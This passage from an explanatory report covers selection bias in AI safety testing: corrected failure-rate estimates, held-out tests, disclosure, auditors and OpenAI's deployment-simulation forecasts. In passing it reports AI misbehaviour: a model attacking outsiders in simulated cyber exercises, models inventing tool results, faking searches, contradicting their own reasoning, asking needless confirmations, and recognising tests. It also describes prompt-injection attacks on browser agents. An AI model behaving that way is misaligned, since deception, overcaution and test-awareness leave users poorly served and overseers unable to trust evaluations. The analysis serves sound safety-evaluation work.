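| Failures | Score | Shrinkage with Beta(2, 98) | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.75% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 1.00% | 1.04% |
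| 3 | 1.00% | 1.25% | 100% |

The last result is absurd. Passing scores average less than three failures however often a model fails, so no failure rate below 100% matches the observed score, and the estimate rises to 100%. A perfect score, by contrast, gets no correction. A single short test contains too little information for this method to work without a prior.

Correcting a passing score works much better with fresh data. Suppose a candidate passes the gate and is then tested on 300 fresh prompts with no pass threshold. The second score is unbiased, but using it alone ignores the data from the first test. Kimani, Todd and Stallard (2013), in *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping*, show how drug trials can combine data from both stages without bias. The method takes the total result, considers all the ways it could have been divided between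 the stages, and excludes those that would have stopped the trial.

Suppose the candidate fails a total of six times. Without a gate, each test would have three failures on average. The gate rules out any split with more than three in the first test. The remaining splits, weighted by their probabilities, average 3.71 failures in the second test, so the estimate is 3.71 / 300, or 1.24%. Pooling the tests would give 1.0%.

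The estimate would be 1.24% even if each test had three failures and both scores were 1.0%. It is higher than both scores because a candidate with six failures in total could easily have had four or more in the first test, and then nobody would have seen its second score.

In Kimani and colleagues' worked example, a made-up trial of three doses of an anxiety drug, the selected dose beat the placebo by 1.85 points in the first stage and 1.40 in the second. The combined unbiased estimate was 1.28, lower than both. Estimating the bias and subtracting it gave 1.14. The true advantage was 1.5, and the uncorrected average of 1.63 was closer to it than either corrected estimate. A correction can therefore make an individual estimate worse, though one example can't show which method is better on average.

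### When removing bias increases the error

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or noise. The table shows both for the Beta(2, 98) pool. The gate again allows three failures in 300 prompts and is followed by 300 fresh prompts with no pass rule. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Estimate | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gate score alone | 0.36 points too low | 0.60 points |
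| Fresh test alone | None | 0.55 points |
| Both tests, simply pooled | 0.18 points too low | 0.41 points |
| Both tests, combined without bias | None | 0.49 points |
| Both tests, with shrinkage and the correct prior | None | 0.36 points |

Pooling the tests leaves half of the bias but gives a smaller typical error than the unbiased combination, which has to make large adjustments when a candidate has many failures. Those adjustments add more error through noise than they remove by correcting bias. Shrinkage does best here because it also uses accurate information about the other candidates.

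Bowden and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated trials that picked the best-performing of six treatments and tested it again. When the treatments were equally good and both stages equally precise, the typical error was 1.23 standard errors for the uncorrected estimate and 1.27 for the unbiased one. Five kinds of shrinkage reduced the error to between 0.65 and 0.92.

Shrinkage helped less when one treatment was much better than the others, because it pulled that treatment's estimate towtheirs. When the best treatment's true effect exceeded the others' by 1.5 first-stage standard errors, the typical errors were 1.14 for the uncorrected estimate, 1.21 for the unbiased one and 0.98 to 1.02 for shrinkage. In one of the 16 scenarios, shrinkage was not reliably better than no correction. Shrinkage could likewise pull the score of a candidate that is much safer than its predecessors towards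 their scores.

Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer estimates with low total error or low bias. Bowden and colleagues consider total error a far better guide to an estimate's worth than bias alone. Robertson and colleagues recommend unbiased or less biased estimates when they are available. In *Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials*, Khan, Kimani and colleagues (2022) also recommend nearly unbiased methods for confirmatory trials, although some of the biased estimates in their simulations were less variable.

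For a safety gate, neither measure is quite enough, because underestimating a failure rate usually does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. The pooled estimate has a low typical error, but it tends to underestimate the failure rate. A developer could reasonably accept a noisier estimate to avoid that. Robertson and colleagues advise choosing the method before the trial. Different methods can give noticeably different estimates from the same trial, so a developer that chose afterwards could pick the one that makes its model look safest.

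### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out an apparent paradox. Most statisticians agree that choosing a result because it looks good calls for a correction, but a Bayesian estimate is the same whether someone chose the treatment in advance or after seeing that it did best.

If the prior correctly describes all the candidates that entered a safety gate, the posterior needs no further correction for selection. A candidate with no failures passes the gate, so once we know it had no failures, learning that it passed adds no information.

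Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, demonstrated this with simulated drug experiments, each comparing ten treatments. Senn picked a treatment at random in half of the experiments and picked the one with the best result in the other half. The treatments picked for their results had higher measured effects. But for any given measured effect, the average true effect was almost the same in both groups, about a fifth of the measured effect. The ordinary Bayesian formula predicts exactly a fifth.

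Senn's explanation is that such a prior already contains an enormous amount of information. His example in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (Senn, 2012) is someone who claims to know how the true effects of all drugs on blood pressure are distributed. To learn this from data, a researcher might need the true effects of hundreds or even thousands of drugs. The results of nine other treatments in the same experiment add nothing to that much knowledge. Few people who choose a prior for convenience know anywhere near this much, and an AI developer with a dozen earlier models certainly doesn't.

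One response is to use a hierarchical prior, which treats the group's average as uncertain too. The other candidates' results then affect the estimate because they provide evidence about the group. In one of Senn's examples, the best treatment has a measured effect of 3, the others average 1, and the ordinary Bayesian estimate is 2. If the five treatments have identical true effects, the hierarchical estimate falls to about 1.3. If their true effects differ enough, it stays at 2 or rises slightly above it. Senn found this dependence on the prior disturbing, because a single experiment may provide little evidence of how much the treatments differ.

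Dawid made a similar point in a comment accompanying Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. When researchers choose what to estimate after seeing the data, the prior's effect on the answer can be "enormously inflated", and a convenient prior may lead to conclusions that nobody should believe.

A Bayesian must always correct for hidden tests of the same candidate. Senn gives the example of splitting 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups and reporting only the best group. Suppose a developer runs ten 300-prompt tests on one model and reports a clean result if it gets one. With the Beta(2, 98) prior, a reader who knows this should estimate a failure rate of 0.70%, instead of the 0.50% that a single clean test would justify. The reader has to use the probability that at least one of the ten tests would be clean, because the reader learns only that at least one was.

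Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, show that the choice of a stopping rule can carry information about the size of an effect. In their example, two researchers collect the same ten measurements. Researcher A always planned to collect ten, while Researcher B would have stopped after five if their average had exceeded a threshold. With the usual prior, both estimate an effect of 0.89. But if people who expect larger effects set higher thresholds, and their expectations are well founded, B's decision to continue is evidence of a high threshold and therefore a large effect. B's estimate then rises to 1.62, closer to the simulated true effect of 2.

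The correction exists only because the threshold is assumed to be linked to the effect. A pass mark could carry similar information if, for example, the developer set stricter marks for models it had other reasons to trust.

### Priors that describe only the survivors

The argument that a Bayesian needs no correction assumes that the prior describes all candidates, including those that fail. A prior based only on candidates that passed can leave much of the bias in place. In the running example, suppose extensive later testing reveals the true failure rates of earlier passing candidates. These rates average 0.92%, and a beta distribution with the same average and spread is roughly Beta(2.8, 303). If the developer uses this distribution as the prior for new passing candidates, its estimates will average 0.75%, which is only about halfway from the new candidates' average score of 0.57% to their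 true average failure rate of 0.92%.

The developer has counted the pass twice, once in choosing which candidates to include in the prior and again in the new candidate's good score. It can fix this by dividing the probability of each score by the candidate's chance of passing. The two effects of the gate then cancel, giving the same answer as a prior for all candidates. This is an example of a more general result that Kristensen and Parner attribute to David Harville, who argued for taking the selection into account and showed that doing so can be equivalent to using a different prior.

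Learning the prior from passing scores alone is even worse. Those scores vary less than sampling noise would predict, so empirical Bayes would estimate no difference between the candidates and give each one an estimate of 0.57%. The average overstatement would be as large as before, but the estimates would look corrected.

### Choosing a prior for an AI model

Outsiders are likely to face this problem, because developers publish far more about the models they release than about the ones they reject. A developer has better records but may still have few comparable models. If it used eight earlier candidates to estimate the reliability of a 300-prompt test whose true reliability is 75%, chance alone could plausibly put the estimate anywhere from zero to 89%, even if the candidates' scores were normally distributed. An estimate of zero would replace every candidate's score with the group average,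 while an estimate of 89% would move each score only 11% of the way toward that average.

Earlier models may also be a poor guide to a new one. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in one of 300. If a developer gave the older model's rate the weight of 100 runs, the estimate for the newer model would be (60 + 1) / (100 + 300), or 15%. That may be far too high if new training fixed the problem, but it would be more reasonable if the newer model behaved well mainly because it recognised the test. The formula does not account for which explanation is true, so someone has to judge how relevant the older model is.

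Another difficulty is that checkpoints from one training run may share the same faults. Suppose half of all runs produce checkpoints whose failure rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, averaging 1%, and half produce worse ones that follow a Beta(3, 97) distribution, averaging 3%. A checkpoint with no failures in 300 prompts has an estimated failure rate of 0.28% if nothing else is known about its run. If tests of other checkpoints from its run show that the run was a bad one, the estimate rises to 0.75%. Wiklund and Burman make the same point about related drugs and suggest a prior that links the drugs' effects.

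With so little evidence about the right prior, it helps to see how much the answer depends on it. The table compares three priors.

| Prior | What it assumes | No failures in 300 | 3 failures in 300 | 30 failures in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 99.8) | Average of 0.2%, most candidates almost never fail | 0.05% | 0.80% | 0.97% |
| Beta(2, 98) | Average of 2%, candidates vary widely | 0.50% | 1.25% | 1.03% |
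| Beta(20, 980) | Average of 2%, candidates are similar | 1.54% | 1.77% | 1.25% |

The highest estimate is about 30 times the lowest for a perfect score on 300 prompts, but the estimates differ by less than a third for 30 failures in 3,000 prompts. The prior therefore matters most for a perfect score, which is the result a developer would most like to report. Running more prompts doesn't fully remove this dependence on the prior if the model still never fails. After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the last two priors give estimates of 0.06% and 0.50%, although both started from an average of 2%.

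Using the test result to weight the priors has its own bias towards optimistic estimates. If a developer gives all three priors equal weight at the start, a perfect score on 300 prompts shifts the weight strongly towards the most optimistic one, and the combined estimate is only 0.09%. That estimate would be right if the three priors really were equally plausible, but if the developer included the optimistic one just for balance, it would mostly reflect that choice.

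A flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, is not cautious either. After a perfect score on 300 prompts, it gives an estimated failure rate of 0.33%, lower than the Beta(2, 98) prior gives, because it has so little weight that the score almost entirely determines the estimate. Wiklund and Burman advise against priors that nearly rule out plausible values close to the pass mark, or that leave no room for surprisingly good or bad results. For a safety gate, this means the prior must allow for a new model that is much worse than any predecessor.

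## Applying the corrections to an AI release

Suppose a developer tests 12 checkpoints on 300 prompts each and picks the one with the fewest failures, which failed once. The second gate allows up to three failures on 300 fresh prompts, and the checkpoint passes with two. The developer then freezes the checkpoint and tests it on 3,000 held-out prompts from the same source, and it fails 24 times.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
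|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 1 / 300 | 0.33% | How did the checkpoint do on the test that selected it? |
| Pooled score | (1 + 2 + 24) / 3,600 | 0.75% | What share of all its test prompts did it fail? |
| Held-out score | 24 / 3,000 | 0.80% (95% interval about 0.5% to 1.2%) | How often does it fail, judging only by data that played no part in choosing it? |
| Shrunken estimate, Beta(2, 98) prior | (2 + 27) / (100 + 3,600) | 0.78% (95% interval about 0.5% to 1.1%) | What is the best single estimate, given what is typical of similar candidates? |

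The first score is weak evidence because the developer had 12 chances to get it. If all 12 checkpoints truly failed on 1.5% of prompts, and each was tested on its own set of prompts, there would still be a 52% chance that at least one failed no more than once.

For a public claim, the developer should use the held-out score, because readers can interpret it without accepting a prior. If users send a million prompts of this kind, the held-out score implies about 8,000 failures, with a plausible range of 5,000 to 12,000, while the first score implies only 3,300.

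The pooled score is only slightly lower than the held-out score because the two gates supplied just a sixth of the prompts.

The shrunken estimate is the most useful figure for the developer's own planning, and it would have been useful from the start. It was 0.75% after the first gate and 0.71% after the second, while the candidate's scores on the three tests rose from 0.33% to 0.67% to 0.80%. But these numbers are invented and happen to suit the prior. With the Beta(20, 980) prior, which assumes the candidates are much more alike, the estimate would have started at 1.62% and ended at 1.02%.

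Whether this candidate meets a 1% limit depends on the rule the developer set beforehand. If the rule required a held-out score below 1%, the candidate passes. If it required 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, the candidate fails, because that rule allows at most 20 failures in 3,000 prompts. Under the Beta(2, 98) prior, there is about an 8% chance that the candidate's true failure rate is above 1%.

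### Matching the correction to the gate

Many real gates have far fewer observations than this. The table shows sample sizes that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Some of these tests had no pass mark, but the sample sizes show how much data a gate of each kind might have.

| Kind of test | Sample size | Best way to deal with luck |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit of behaviour | About 4,100 sessions from 2,100 scenarios | Hold out some scenarios |
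| Attacks on a browser agent | 110 environments, ten attempts each | Hold out some environments |
| Expert red-teaming by one outside firm | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | Use a prior and measure how often the method catches unsafe models |
| Human exercise in biology | Five teams, 16 hours | Publish every result with its uncertainty |
| Long influence campaigns run by an agent | Eight attempts per scenario at each difficulty | Use a prior and report a wide interval |

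The automated audit is large enough to split. A developer could choose a checkpoint using a random half of the 2,100 scenarios and confirm the choice on the other half. The average score from each half would be about 1.4 times as noisy as the average from the full set. The developer should split by scenario, not by session, so that all sessions from the same scenario stay in the same half.

The browser test shows why the number of attempts can be misleading. It measures prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads during a task. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, all in the same ten environments. Even if the successes were spread as evenly as possible across those ten, the test was only about as informative as 400 independent attempts. A similar test of agents that operate a desktop had 2,800 attempts but only 14 scenarios,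 so holding out half the scenarios would leave seven.

Anthropic never used the 110 browser environments in training, but they are a held-out test only if the developer also avoids using their results to choose a checkpoint.

Kaur argues that a whole expert red-teaming campaign counts as one trial, however many requests it includes, because the expert adapts each request to the model's last answer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is unsafe, and its red-teaming method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models. If the method succeeds against only 10% of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 3%. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models, the chance falls only to 14%. Developers could measure the method's success rate against unsafe models by trying it on one known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that they almost never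 report this rate.

The developer also has to define what counts as a successful attack before the campaign. Trajectory Labs, the firm that spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1, got no working attack from that model alone. In four sessions, it got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers with help from a weaker model. Whether the model passes could depend on whether those sessions count as successful attacks.

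Human tests are even smaller. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone make a weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. In the biology exercise, two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. All five teams worked with the model and people skilled in using it. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. But the specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even that ranking alone would not have been convincing evidence that specialists did better.

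The winner's curse may be weaker in these tests, because few developers can afford to repeat a human trial on 12 checkpoints and pick the best. Anthropic ran two trials of how much Claude Mythos Preview helped people with biology tasks, and it may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The main problem with these trials is noise. Participants in the 2026 biology exercise also generally used an earlier snapshot without safeguards, so evaluators still have to estimate how well the result applies to the released model.

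A prior has the most influence on estimates for long agent tasks. If a model has no failures in eight independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 31%. The Beta(2, 98) prior gives an estimate of 1.9%, which is close to the pool average of 2% it started from, so a developer that reports 1.9% is mostly reporting its belief about earlier models.

Shrinkage can't correct a safety judgment that rests on an overall impression instead of a score. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, argues that Anthropic's tests for the most serious biological and autonomy risks have become "largely vibe checks" because models keep saturating the formal tests. The developer can still write down beforehand which findings would stop the release, and record a result as inconclusive when the test can't settle the question. Anthropic recorded a result as inconclusive when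 a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored near the ceiling of its influence test.

### What a developer should publish

System cards rarely give enough of a model's selection history for readers to make these corrections themselves. Five entries would cover most of what they need:

| What to publish | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 12 checkpoints |
| Attempts at each gate | 12 at the first, one at the second, one at the held-out test |
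| Changes after failures | No retraining; 11 checkpoints not chosen |
| Tests kept aside | 3,000 prompts, used once, after the candidate was frozen |
| Corrected estimates | 0.80% held out (0.5% to 1.2%); 0.78% with a Beta(2, 98) prior, 1.02% with Beta(20, 980) |

Existing proposals cover other parts of this record. Kaur's template includes exact counts of failures and trials, the evidence needed for a decision, and how strongly failures on related prompts are correlated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators of AI agents report the exact model, its tools and retries, and repeated trials instead of only the best case. Neither includes the number of candidates tested, which matters most for the winner's curse.

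Even basic counts are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result, in the 2023 model card for Claude 2, was that four of 328 prompts produced harmful responses. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the card did not say how many responses were harmful. A reader could calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

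The number of tries the model had at each task matters too. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A report needs to give this number as well as the number of times the developer tried to pass the gate. Stein-Perlman also criticises developers for not explaining what results would change their minds. Publishing the pass rule would fix this for any gate that has one.

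The record should specify the whole system tested. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect certain topics, they pass the request to an older model. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions where this had happened, so the failure rate described the combined system, not just the new model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing results both with and without safeguards. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards block that ability.

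A developer can still leave results out of an otherwise accurate report. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but wrote that its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy", noting, for example, that it left out a borderline audit result. Anthropic replied that the result was within the noise. That is a sensible reason to ignore one result, but readers can't tell how many others the developer dropped for the same reason.

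### What the corrections cost

A strict confirmation rule can reject many good models. If the rule allows up to 20 failures in 3,000 prompts, a candidate with a true failure rate of 0.8% passes only 24% of the time, even though that rate is below the 1% limit. With 30,000 prompts, the developer could allow up to 271 failures with the same confidence, and the same candidate would pass about 98% of the time. When additional prompts are easy to run, it is therefore better to lengthen the test than to loosen the rule.

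Correcting twice for the same selection would also reject good models. A cautious developer might divide its 5% error allowance by 12 because it started with 12 checkpoints. It could then allow only 16 failures in the held-out test instead of 20. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass 66% of the time instead of 92%. This correction is unnecessary because the developer ran the held-out test on only one checkpoint. It would need to divide the allowance only if it planned to test other candidates after a failure.

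Delaying a release can also reduce safety. If the model already in use fails on 2% of prompts and its replacement on 0.8%, the delay causes about 12,000 extra failures for every million prompts the old model answers. This argument doesn't work if the new model can cause much worse harm than the old one, or if people will use it for riskier tasks.

Kaur shows how a developer could weigh the two kinds of mistake. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Suppose also that the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. A test without failures then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 before release is worthwhile. This takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, but 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. The method makes the trade-off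 explicit, but how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay is still a judgement.

Fresh items can be very expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that an evaluation company asked to build a harder cybersecurity test would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A zero-failure test for a 1% bound needs 299 items, so if each item needed its own flaw, the flaws alone would cost about $15 million to $30 million. For a gate like this, a small held-out set with a wide interval may be the only realistic choice.

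Held-out tests can also leak. Even if an outsider writes the prompts, running them on the developer's servers may let the developer see them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep the test sets and control access to them. These bodies could also retire prompts after use, or run the final test on a copy of the model that they control. Retiring prompts means paying for new ones, and handing over a copy requires the developer to trust the outsider with its model.

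### Who could run the confirmation

Outside testers are the obvious choice to run a held-out test, but they often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists the access periods that companies and testers have made public. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with two versions of GPT-5.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. An AI model did much of the research for the list, with human spot checks. Many access periods are not public, so the list may not be typical of the industry.

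Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester in that position may hesitate to publish a bad result. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a confidentiality and accuracy review before publication. This review can catch mistakes, but the developer should not be able to decide whether the score appears.

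Three days may still be enough for a test that is ready to run. At ten prompts a minute, 3,000 short prompts take five hours. But 3,000 hour-long tasks, run 20 at a time, would take more than six days. Designing a new test can take even longer. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Outsiders should therefore prepare the confirmation test before the candidate is ready and use the short access period only to run it.

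Outside assessors also need the right version of the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes outside assessors receiving early checkpoints of GPT-5. Early access gives a developer time to fix problems, and Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that models could already cause harm during training or internal tests. But early testing can't replace a final test that uses different prompts on the frozen release candidate.

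The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes confirmatory assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). These assessments check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions, and can include repeating the tests or reviewing the methods. An auditor with access to internal records could count the checkpoints, look for abandoned attempts and confirm that no earlier decision used the held-out prompts. These checks don't require running the model, so an auditor could do much of the work without delaying the release.

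Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised to set up an internal safety team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

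These commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments Stan lists mentions a held-out test or a count of candidates. The companies could add both to the standards due in January. The internal team could run the final test on prompts from an outside body, and the auditor could check the record of attempts. This would be less independent than having outsiders run the test, but it would fit the access outsiders have now.

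## Comparing safety forecasts with behaviour after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can compare how often it fails with how often the tests suggested it would. A gap may arise because the developer chose a model that did well on the tests partly by luck. But conversations, tools and instructions can also change at release, so the gap alone doesn't show its cause. OpenAI has published a detailed comparison of this kind, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation.

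### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
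4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have an AI grader count the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

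The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty. The results describe only part of the models' use because the team left out some conversations, including those from business accounts and those with attached files.

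The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### How the forecasts turned out

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases) with the actual rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratios, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

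The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecasts would have given about 0.87.

The simulation was more useful for predicting large changes. The team compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations picked because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Both methods covered nine categories, and in 13 cases a category became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where the measured failure rate was 0% for every model and so could not show a change.

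However, a developer can't know before release which categories will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts did so in 16.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
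| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

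Overall, the forecasts did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. The team scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Judged by the ratio between forecast and outcome, it did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less.

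The evidence that the simulation gives more accurate rates than Challenging Prompts is also limited. The simulation did better in six of nine categories, and the average difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). But the team had corrected an error in its analysis after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the result as confirmation. The forecasts registered before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

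### Whether models recognised the simulation

Replaying real conversations made the tests much harder to recognise. The team had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, and separately checked how often the model's reasoning mentioned how people would oversee or grade it.

| Source of conversations | Classified as tests | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
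| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 99% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The classifications seemed to depend mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The match may be weaker for newer models and longer tasks. When OpenAI simulated internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so the comparison is imperfect. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the later version's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed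 more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the errors do not measure selection bias

Williams and colleagues traced the forecast errors to two sources, the conversations and the environment, by comparing three rates for GPT-5.4. The first came from simulating the model on GPT-5.2's conversations, the second from simulating it on its own conversations, and the third from actual use. The two simulations differ only in the conversations. The second simulation and actual use differ in the environment, which includes the tools and the software that generates the replies.

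Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it has since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of only 1.2 for a later version of the simulation.

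Neither of these sources is a selection effect. The April forecasts could not have influenced the choice of GPT-5.4, because OpenAI had already released it. If chance made some forecasts too low, it should have made others too high. They were too low in 12 categories and too high in seven. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least 12 of the 19 would be too low about 18% of the time.

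Selection bias could appear if OpenAI starts choosing models by their simulated failure rates, and it might be hard to notice among the other errors. Suppose a developer simulates 200,000 replies for each of ten equally safe candidates and picks the one with the fewest failures of a certain kind. If the true rate is 100 per 100,000, the chosen model's simulated rate will average about 89, too low by a factor of 1.1. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, it will average about 2.7, too low by a factor of 1.8. The first error is well below the median error OpenAI reported, and the second is only slightly above it.

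### What a single case can show

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common in real use as in the simulation, but this is not an example of the winner's curse. The forecast was made after the release, so it played no part in choosing the model. Luck also can't explain a gap this large. If the team replayed all of its roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast was based on about three failures, while the actual rate would have produced about 70. Most of the gap remained when the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, which suggests that the environment was the main cause. Someone who knew only the forecast and the outcome would find it harder to rule out selection.

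Calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI was not yet tracking it. Williams and colleagues later found that their automated audit would have caught it before that release. The problem was therefore partly a gap in testing, and OpenAI had no score for calculator hacking that could have been too good by luck. OpenAI could still have happened to choose a checkpoint that did it unusually often. It would need to run the rejected checkpoints on the same conversations to find out. If they did it just as often, their shared training would be a more likely cause than the choice of checkpoint.

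Claude Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders, which also came to light after its release, are no easier to attribute. Anthropic's earlier tests did not include an exercise like the one in which the attacks happened. This difference in conditions could explain why the model had looked safe, even if luck played no part in its original scores.

### A comparison that could isolate selection

A developer could separate luck from changed conditions by measuring the same frozen model four times, changing one thing at a time. The developer would first split its old conversations randomly into two halves and use only one half to choose the model.

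| Measurement | Conversations | Environment | Failures per 100,000 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score used to choose the model | First half of the old ones | Simulated | 10 | |
| Retest | Second half of the old ones | Simulated | 14 | 1.4 times, from luck in selection |
| Replay after release | New ones | Simulated | 15 | 1.07 times, from different conversations |
| Actual rate | New ones | Real | 30 | 2 times, from the environment |

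The model fails three times as often as expected from its first score, but selection accounts for only a factor of 1.4. Williams and colleagues already have the last three measurements for GPT-5.4, but they lack the first, a score of the kind OpenAI used to choose the model.

The graders, system prompt and safeguards have to stay the same throughout. This is difficult because OpenAI changes system prompts while a model is in use. In the team's data, a behaviour's rate typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The developer should therefore collect the new conversations and measure the actual rate over the same few days.

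A single retest can also differ from the first score by chance, so the developer would need to average over many behaviours or releases.

The first is to compare behaviours that decided the release with behaviours that did not. Before the retest, the developer would record which scores had influenced its choice. If selection made the model look safer than it is, those scores should get worse on average, while the others should stay about the same. Both groups of scores come from the same model and conversations, so a change in the model or the conversations should affect both groups. The control is weaker if a candidate that scores well by chance on one behaviour tends to do so on related ones too.

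The second is to retest the rejected candidates on the same second half of the conversations. Luck would make the chosen model look worse on the retest and the rejected ones look better. If the second half contained harder conversations, all the models would tend to look worse.

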